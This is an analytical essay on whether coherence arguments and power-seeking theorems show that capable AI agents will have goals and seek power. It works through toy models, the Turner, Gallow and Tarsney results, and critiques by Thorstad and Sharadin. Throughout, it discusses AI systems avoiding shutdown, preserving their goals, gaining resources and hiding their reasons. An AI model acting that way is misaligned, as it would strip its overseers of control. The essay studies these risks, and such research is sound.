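Sometimes the behavior may involve no plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose developers rewarded it for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a trick that opens doors, without considering what the owner believes.

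One recommended test of a goal claim about a language model is to change what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behavior changes to match. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues instead ask a model how likely it thinks various possibilities are, and work out which preferences would make its decisions reasonable given those probabilities. This removes much of the freedom to adjust the assumed beliefs and goals together, as long as the model acts on the probabilities it reports. If it acts on different ones, the method will attribute the wrong preferences to it.

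## Does training make goals about outcomes likely?

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* separates two reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. Intelligence might imply goals by itself, or people might be especially likely to build systems that have them. Shah argued only against the first and left the second for his next post. A forecaster can therefore accept his whole argument and still ask what kinds of system developers' methods tend to produce.

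### Pressure to become consistent

An agent's preferences can conflict even when its behavior looks consistent. Grace describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It offers $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evenings only. The user pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An onlooker could say the program wanted exactly this series of deals. But suppose it actually cares about whether the user has a membership, how good the membership is, and how much money the user has, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change.

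The program's makers also have a reason to fix it, and any selection process that rewards success favors fixing it too. Consistent agents may beat inconsistent ones in competition. Grace focuses on agents that correct themselves and expects the other routes to work similarly, though she says she hasn't thought them through.

She guesses that correction usually makes an agent more goal-directed, and that few creatures would correct themselves into behaving like the twitching robot. Suppose a creature doesn't mind whether it trades ten blue balls for a red one, or fifteen, or any number in between. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades, or an unrelated desire such as riding a dolphin. A fixed rate helps it waste less, so it gets more of what it already wanted.

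The strength of this pressure is unknown. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to change without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. It must respond by becoming consistent rather than, for instance, concluding that losing money is good. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. Grace notes that people still violate the axioms in well-known experiments, even though the pressure could have acted on humans for hundreds of thousands of years.

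In the comments on Grace's post, she and Shah found that they disagreed less than they had thought. She distinguished having goals weakly, which means that a drive toward something affects at least some decisions, from having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that pressure toward consistency could turn weak goals into strong ones, but he questioned the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything. Grace thought a system with no goals probably wouldn't face this pressure. If so, the pressure can only strengthen goals that already exist, and a forecaster needs another reason to expect a system to have even weak goals.

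### What would a real maximizer be?

Ngo doubted that even the step from weak to strong goals was clear enough to assess. The claim is that anything with weak goals has a reason to become an expected-utility maximizer. He thought nobody knew what this meant for a real agent, as opposed to one in a theorem, though he didn't think it was false.

Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but nobody could say how many health points a person has. Kokotajlo replied that if theorems showed doctors how to assign such points when deciding whom to treat first, that would be a great advance, even if "damage" remained undefined. Ngo agreed that the points could help with that decision. But he said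 that an engineer who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism, and he thought people who design AI systems in terms of utility make the same mistake.

In December 2019, Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is a maximizer if treating it as one is the best way to predict it. This may be best because it saves work or because it makes the prediction shorter, much as Dennett argued for the intentional stance. Fernandez expected that people would do best to treat most systems more intelligent than themselves as maximizers, or something close, but he left the argument for another post.

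Shah answered that, as an argument about risk, this would also apply to laptops. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His reply works against the version about saving work, which depends on what the observer knows. It works less well against the version about length, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge.

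Another commenter saw a problem with both versions. To learn whether a proposed system is best treated as a maximizer, we have to work out what it would do and compare that with what various maximizers would do. Anyone who can do this could check directly whether the system would deceive people. So Fernandez may have described what goal-directedness is, but we can't use his account to predict whether the next system will have it.

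### What training removes

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote under Shah's post that the objection no longer addressed the original argument. Returning to the example of the agent that pays to swap fruit in a circle, he argued that almost any training that grades later outcomes will penalize circular strategies, as natural selection did in animals. Training would eliminate a preference for a history full of circular trades, he argued, even though an agent could in principle have one. He took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that this had happened, because agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too disorganized to carry it out.

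He is right about circles that reduce the reward. Suppose developers train an agent in the five-cell row. It starts in cell 1, can count its steps, and gets a reward of 1 if it is in cell 5 after the tenth step. Walking there takes four steps, so it can spend the other six going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and still get the full reward. This training gives it no reason to stop. If the reward instead shrinks by a tenth for every step the agent takes to reach cell 5, going straight there earns 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, while the detour earns 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so training will tend to remove the detour.

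Training also doesn't change a preference that already produces the right behavior. An agent that liked stepping right would score as well in this row as one that wanted to reach cell 5. But with enough varied tasks, a list of favorite moves becomes too long for any machine to store. A commenter on Shah's post, who co-wrote the reward-modeling paper, made a related point: a policy that is effectively random over all histories would need a table larger than the physical universe. Shah replied that one could still build the twitching robot, which needs no such table.

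The twitching robot's policy is simple, but it would fail almost any training that graded results. Other odd policies perform well but need enormous lookup tables. Training a machine of limited size on varied tasks works against both kinds of policy, so it gives us a much stronger reason to expect goals about outcomes than intelligence alone does. Such training doesn't rule out simple habits that happen to work, such as running right in CoinRun.

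### An argument in two parts

A reply to Yudkowsky, apparently by Steven Byrnes, splits the case for danger into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matter to a highly competent agent, it will pursue dangerous means to them.

On this reading, Shah's point is that the argument needs both parts. An agent might want to act at random from moment to moment, without planning, and even perfect competence at satisfying that desire would not make it dangerous in this way. The writer accepts Yudkowsky's remark about training as a perfectly good way to fill the gap in the first part, and adds that developers already train systems on outcomes. But the remark is a claim about what developers do, and it does not follow from any theorem about consistent choice. The writer strongly expects powerful future AI systems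 to care almost exclusively about outcomes. He still wants people to argue for this openly, because without a proof there is room to look for ways of building systems that care about other things too.

This division seems right. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't affect the indicator utility function. Shah needed that function only to show that the first part requires a reason, and his construction gives no evidence against the reason Yudkowsky supplied. Shah had earlier written that people were likely to build goal-directed agents.

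Some of the 2026 dispute was about the title of Shah's post. One commenter said the post made a valid point but that its title was false and had misled many people. Another objected that the term "coherence arguments" covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, and that many of them do support goal-directed behavior. The two-part reply defended the title. The usual arguments assume that an agent is satisfying its own preferences, whatever they are. If "coherent" instead means "effective at bringing about future outcomes," coherence does imply goals, but mostly by definition.

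Yudkowsky's own essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, supports the narrower usage. It argues against circular preferences but adds that this reasoning doesn't show which option an agent should prefer.

Similar disputes had come up before. When *There are no coherence theorems* appeared in 2023, a critic compared Thornley to someone who denies that the impossibility theorems about voting are real theorems and then accuses everyone who mentions them of making an error. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition from earlier writers. Shah's title originally said "imply." In the comments on Grace's post, Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" instead, because "imply" often means "make likely" in everyday speech. The title now says "entail."

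### The classroom stock market

The defender of the title also described a class of high-school students who trade imaginary shares. They all want the price display to show their favorite numbers, such as 69 or 666, and none of them cares about finishing with a lot of play money. Anyone who did want play money could find easy profits everywhere, but the students would not take them.

His opponent answered that these students would soon run out of money. Suppose shares trade at $50 and a student pays $69 for one so that the display shows 69. If she then sells it for $50, she loses $19. Starting with $1,000, she can do this about fifty times before she can no longer afford a share at $69. After that, the students who still have money set the prices. Random differences in how students trade are enough to leave most of the money with those who lose least, even if nobody wants to be consistent.

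Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on the teacher. If she hands out new play money every morning, losses never build up and the odd prices continue. If she doesn't, the prices become more sensible, although the students' wishes don't change. So this kind of selection needs losses that accumulate and something the losers can't replace. A company that drops AI systems for wasting its money meets both conditions, but only for preferences that cost it money.

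*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes a similar distinction. One speaker says that systems that control valuable resources tend to be hard to drain, because competitors would otherwise take those resources, but sees no equally strong reason for their preferences to be independent of the path they have taken. Thornley's collector is an agent with path-dependent preferences, since her choices depend on what she has already turned down. The other speaker thinks systems that control valuable resources also have an obvious reason to avoid path dependence.

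### Which kind of training?

Byrnes gives three possible reasons for expecting ruthless AI systems that care only about outcomes. Such systems may outcompete others, preferences about outcomes may override other preferences within a single system, or training may produce such systems directly. He thinks each reason has some merit but none is conclusive. A commenter on Shah's post had made a version of the second argument, that a goal-directed part of an AI would tend to purge the rest. Shah thought this seemed right but said that proving it would require some assumption about what the rest was like.

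The argument from training depends on the training method. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that algorithms that choose actions by reinforcement learning or by searching through plans would, if they worked, tend to produce AI willing to exterminate humanity. He excludes today's large language models because he thinks they get most of their ability from imitating text. A system that imitates people would presumably pick up some of their concern for promises and fairness, and that concern isn't only about outcomes.

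Developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the result, for instance by running a model's code. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* calls this a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning concern for results. Yudkowsky and Byrnes therefore agree that such training pushes models toward concern for results. It remains uncertain how much of it is needed before that concern overrides what a model learned by imitation.

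Shah's expectations also changed with the technology. When he wrote his post, he doubted that scaling up reinforcement learning alone would lead to general AI. He later gave that approach a better chance, which made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, though he still thought it unclear whether the approach leads to them.

### Evidence that would help

Experiments could separate the effect of training on results from the effect of general ability. Researchers could train one copy of a model to imitate records of good work and another only on whether the work succeeded, until both did the tasks equally well. Then they could change the tasks so that the familiar method no longer worked. If training on results produces goals about results, the second copy should switch methods more often. Equal rates of switching would suggest that something the copies share, such as their earlier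 training, matters more.

Another test involves detours. An agent trained without a penalty for extra steps may often go in circles. Researchers can then tell it that each step now carries a penalty. If it stops circling at once, without further training, it was probably taking penalties into account all along. If it continues, the circling was a habit that training had never discouraged.

Researchers could also test Grace's guess about self-correction by showing an agent that its own choices waste money, letting it rewrite its instructions, and seeing what it changes. She would expect a change like adopting the fixed price of twelve blue balls. If the agent instead said it had wanted every one of those trades, that would be evidence against her guess.

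Mazeika and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues compared larger and smaller language models. Their comparisons don't settle whether training makes goals about outcomes likely, because they don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training on results.

Demand also matters, because developers choose their training methods partly according to what customers will pay for. Records of how much training grades long projects and how much imitates good answers would help a forecaster more than another theorem about consistent choice. The length of the projects matters too, because an agent that cares only whether its code passes a test this afternoon cares about an outcome, but not about much that happens after today.

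## Does the objection undermine the case that capable agents seek power?

Even if a system has goals that extend beyond today, it is dangerous in the way people fear only if it also has a reason to gain power over its surroundings. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in 2008 and 2012 that almost any goal would give it such a reason. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means serve many different final goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists the means Bostrom had in mind: staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine built to calculate digits of pi and one built to paint a logo on the moon will both do better if nobody switches them off.

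The twitching robot maximizes a utility function and does nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that everything that maximizes a utility function seeks power, but not to the claim that most such things do, just as a penguin doesn't disprove that most birds fly. Bostrom made only the weaker claim, about a wide range of goals and situations. That claim is harder to check than the one about birds, because "most" implies a count and utility functions are harder to count.

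### Three rooms and a closet

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a closet and stays there for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall and must then choose one of three rooms to stay in for good. Its utility depends only on where it ends up, and we draw the utilities of the closet and the three rooms independently from the same distribution. Each of these four places is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

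The draws don't have to be independent. Take any four different numbers, such as 10, 4, 3 and 1, and assign them to the four places in every possible order. In 6 of the 24 orders the closet gets the 10, and in the other 18 one of the rooms does.

If utility depends on the whole history, including what the robot does in the closet, then waving its left arm, waving its right arm and keeping still there make three different histories. If there is only one way to behave in each of the three rooms on the right, there are three histories on each side, and going right is best with probability 1/2. If the robot can make ten different gestures in the closet, the closet is best with probability 10/13.

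Grouping outcomes also changes the result. If all three rooms have a window, the closet has none, and the robot cares only about having a window, then the rooms all have the same utility and the probability is again 1/2.

The vacuity objection therefore becomes a question about the distribution of utility functions. We can't predict which way the robot will go just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function. If we assume the function is drawn at random, we can infer something, but what we can infer depends on what the utilities range over and how we draw them.

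### What the theorems show

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general versions of the 3/4 result. Shah, who invented the twitching robot, is a co-author. The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that reward depends only on the state.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, draw a reward function at random and work out the highest discounted total the agent could get from there. Subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and rescale the rest so that it becomes an average reward per step. Then average over many draws:

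POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in state s and V(s) is the best total from s onward. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the closet has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The proofs rely on symmetry. Suppose a reward function makes it best to go left. If we swap the closet's reward with that of one of the rooms, going right becomes best. Every reward function that favors left can therefore be paired with a rearrangement of the same rewards that favors right. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the action with more options as favor the other action.

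Even if more arrangements favor going right than going left, that means less when many favor neither. Suppose three of the four places are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0. Going right is strictly better only if the closet is the place worth 0, which is true in a quarter of the arrangements. In the rest, the robot can get 1 on either side. Going left is never strictly better, so more arrangements favor right, but in three-quarters of them the robot has no reason to avoid the closet.

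One of the theorems holds at any discount rate, but it requires that the futures available after one action include an exact copy of those available after the other, with only the states swapped. The fork fails this condition because the robot has to spend a step in the hall. With uniform rewards, the probability that going right is best at the fork is 0.5 + 0.25γ, which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9 but only 50% at γ = 0, when the robot cares only about the next step.

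Another theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, so one step in the hall makes no difference to them. Such agents tend to end up in the larger set of places where they could stay. If being switched off is one state with no way out, and the agent could settle in many others, most rearrangements of the rewards make it best to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its scoring. Moving into a ghost leads immediately to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available, so most reward functions favor staying alive for now.

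Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. A state's power is an average across reward functions, so a few that benefit enormously can raise it even if most would do better elsewhere. They add that they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in this sense will take it away from others.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents are optimal, since real systems rarely are. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its settings can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. In one example, a procedure receives a number from 1 to 6, picks A if the number is 1, and picks B otherwise. It picks B for five of its six settings without calculating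 the value of anything. A procedure that picks A at every setting is not retargetable.

This result avoids the vacuity objection in its original form because it holds whether or not the procedure maximizes anything. But it is about most settings, and developers don't choose settings at random, so it may not apply to the ones they choose.

### When utility depends on histories

Turner also worked out what happens when utility depends on histories. His example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies," meaning that it can go on choosing pixels but the image never changes again.

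Suppose the image has four pixels and the agent makes four moves. If it starts with pixel 2 instead, it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to continue, which lead to only eight different final images. With independent random utilities, the results are:

| What utility depends on | Futures after dying | Futures after surviving | Chance that surviving is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | 89% |
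| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 64 | 98% |
| The images and the agent's own moves | 64 | 64 | 50% |

The dead agent's moves have no effect, but a utility function over moves can still rank them. Turner concluded that the convergence comes from caring about observations or states of the world. He wrote that if we draw utilities at random over actions as well as observations, optimal behavior will tend to look like random twitching. Shah's robot is then a typical maximizer rather than an exception.

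He also noted that the advantage of surviving disappears if each image records the agent's last move, because the dead agent then has 64 different sequences of images. The same loophole arises when states record the past.

A commenter on these results described a chess experiment in which an engine gave every position a random score and played against itself at different search depths. The deeper search consistently won. It tended to choose moves that gave its pieces more freedom, because a move that leads to more positions is more likely to lead to one with an extreme score. Freedom of movement is also useful in real chess. An engine that looks only one move ahead does not favor such moves.

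In 2023 Turner added a note that this work was technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment." Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend. His reasons were that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. During training, reward mostly adjusts the network, which may end up with a different goal. So even a perfect count of reward functions wouldn't count the goals that trained systems might have.

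### Which random draw?

Counting every rearrangement equally is only one way to weigh utility functions. Another might be to favor simple goals by giving a goal that takes n bits to describe a weight of 2^(−n). If the goal of being in the closet takes two bits and the goal of being in any one of the three rooms takes four, the closet gets a weight of 1/4 and the rooms together get 3/16. The robot then goes left, to the closet, with probability 4/7. One defender of the theorems argued that rearranging a reward function makes it only slightly more complicated, so most simple goals should still favor power. He later withdrew the argument but still expected something similar to hold in practice.

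Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI will have desires and that, without careful design, they will be like a random draw from all possible desires. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia and asks what she is likely to choose. In the decisions he considers most realistic, outcomes that follow different choices count as different, because Sia may care about what she does as well as what results. That gives her desires much of the freedom that the vacuity objection relies on.

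If Sia has just two acts to choose from, neither is more likely to be the better one. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose two acts have certain results and a third leads to a coin toss between two other results. Averaging makes the third act's expected utility less extreme, so it is less often the highest. If utilities follow a bell curve, Sia chooses it about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35%.
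- **Having more choices later.** Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine later prizes. Today's prize is the best of the ten only a tenth of the time, so she usually waits.
- **Keeping her desires.** Sia will soon choose between two prizes. If she changes her desires first, she will take the first prize whatever she wants now. By keeping them she can get the better of two results instead of one fixed result, so with independent draws from the same distribution she keeps them with probability 2/3.

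Only the last of these is on Bostrom's list. A bias toward having more choices can even favor risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette. Gallow also points out that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

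In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that most agents with random desires would first gain more control over the world and use it later. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. More plans may begin by gaining power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The critic answered that Gallow was comparing whole plans when the question is about first moves. Any two plans may be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all the best plans begin with "improve technology." In the fork example, the closet is better than any particular room half the time, but the robot still goes right with probability 3/4.

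To set both biases aside, the critic proposed a case with no chance in it and the same number of options at every step. An agent can either change any quantity in the world by 0.01 a million times, or spend its first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 changes of 0.1. The critic expected most agents to want the larger changes. But both plans reach almost the same number of final states, because larger steps land on more widely spaced points. If each state's utility is an independent draw, better technology gives no real advantage. If the agent wants as much as possible of some quantity, which is a very particular kind of goal, better technology gets it ten times as far. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the distribution of utilities, though the critic acknowledged only that it depended somewhat on it.

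### Power over probabilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes weaker assumptions about how goals arise. He assumes that no outcome is favored in advance, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to the possible outcomes.

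If one situation lets the agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the hall also had a door to the closet, going right would never be worse than going left, and it would usually be better. If, whatever the agent wants, a situation lets it improve on every option elsewhere, every agent that isn't indifferent will choose that situation. Having more money, energy or computing power might come close to being such a situation.

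Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate the claim about survival. A dead agent can't affect anything, while a living one could bring about roughly the same result by doing nothing. This argument works only if the two results count as the same outcome. If utility may distinguish "switched off" from "idle by choice," the only outcome available to the dead agent is no longer among the living agent's options.

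Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all of these cases and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One form of power lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second form lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that likes everything except one outcome should eliminate that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its probability, because 1/4 is more than 1/9. So we can't predict which form of power an agent will seek without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

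The prediction is much firmer for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer any other situation, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than about one that has to compete with many others. When there are many competitors, seeking power can be risky and can rule out other attractive options, such as a quiet life.

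Tarsney also considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents might still choose power more often than not. That seems right, but the stronger these preferences are, the closer the odds of choosing power get to even. And developers who train a system to defer to people are trying to make an aversion more likely than an attraction.

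An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each could get any topping just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to pursued

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Thorstad could use more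 money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He objects that the theorems make almost no assumptions about designers. The fact that a good reward function has many bad rearrangements shows that designers have to choose with some care, but not that they will choose badly. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting rearrangements doesn't establish how hard it is to find one.

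Thorstad also discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe and maximizes the sum of its utilities for each region. If it doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take the resources there whenever it has a better use for them elsewhere. This would be alarming if people lived in that region. But the agent takes their resources because Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume it is indifferent to the region, and their model doesn't estimate how likely such indifference is.

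Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that whether an action promotes a goal, in the sense of making success more likely, depends on the alternative it is compared with. Acquiring extreme resources would promote almost any goal compared with acquiring none. That is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options, and people could avoid this by making sure that every agent has moderate resources. It would be more worrying if agents had reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals don't give them one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

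Someone who only wants gum is indifferent among all the futures in which he gets it. Independent random draws almost never produce a goal like this, because they give every outcome a different utility. He resembles the robots for which three of the four places are worth 1. Most of those robots had no reason to avoid the closet.

Calculating digits of pi is different, because there are always more digits to calculate. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended in this way. He adds that vast resources might be useful to *have* but not worth *pursuing*, since the attempt is difficult and could fail disastrously. This second reply is weaker for a very capable agent with plenty of time, because the attempt is less likely to fail and the delay matters little. It is stronger when there is a deadline. Gallow's example is an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as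 soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources would only make the customer wait longer.

### What survives

The vacuity objection defeats any argument that intelligent agents will seek power just because they maximize expected utility. It also defeats the claim that most utility functions favor power, if utility may depend on an agent's own actions and every rearrangement of a utility function counts equally. In Turner's example, as many utility functions then favor dying as surviving, and more power gives no general advantage.

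The objection doesn't affect the theorems about utilities over outcomes, which are correct on their own assumptions. But anyone who applies them to a real system has to show that its preferences are mostly about outcomes and that the process that produced them didn't systematically favor goals that make little use of power. Byrnes identified the first requirement as a gap when he split the argument in two, and Yudkowsky tries to fill it with his point about training. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, for example if developers trained a system entirely on results but gave it only small tasks with early deadlines.

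Another version of the argument starts with a particular kind of system rather than a count of utility functions. An example is an AI that a company has trained to make as much money as possible over many years. More resources would help such a system at almost every stage, and being switched off would stop it from making more money. This argument doesn't depend on what a random agent would do, so the existence of twitching robots doesn't refute it.

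This version of the argument works only if the company's training produces a lasting, open-ended concern for money that outweighs whatever else the system has learned to care about, such as obeying instructions. The conclusion that this would lead to catastrophe also requires that the system have a realistic chance of gaining a great deal of power at people's expense. Two forecasters could accept all the theorems and still disagree about whether the system would let the company switch it off, because one expects training to produce that concern for money and the other expects it to produce a system that behaves like a conscientious employee.
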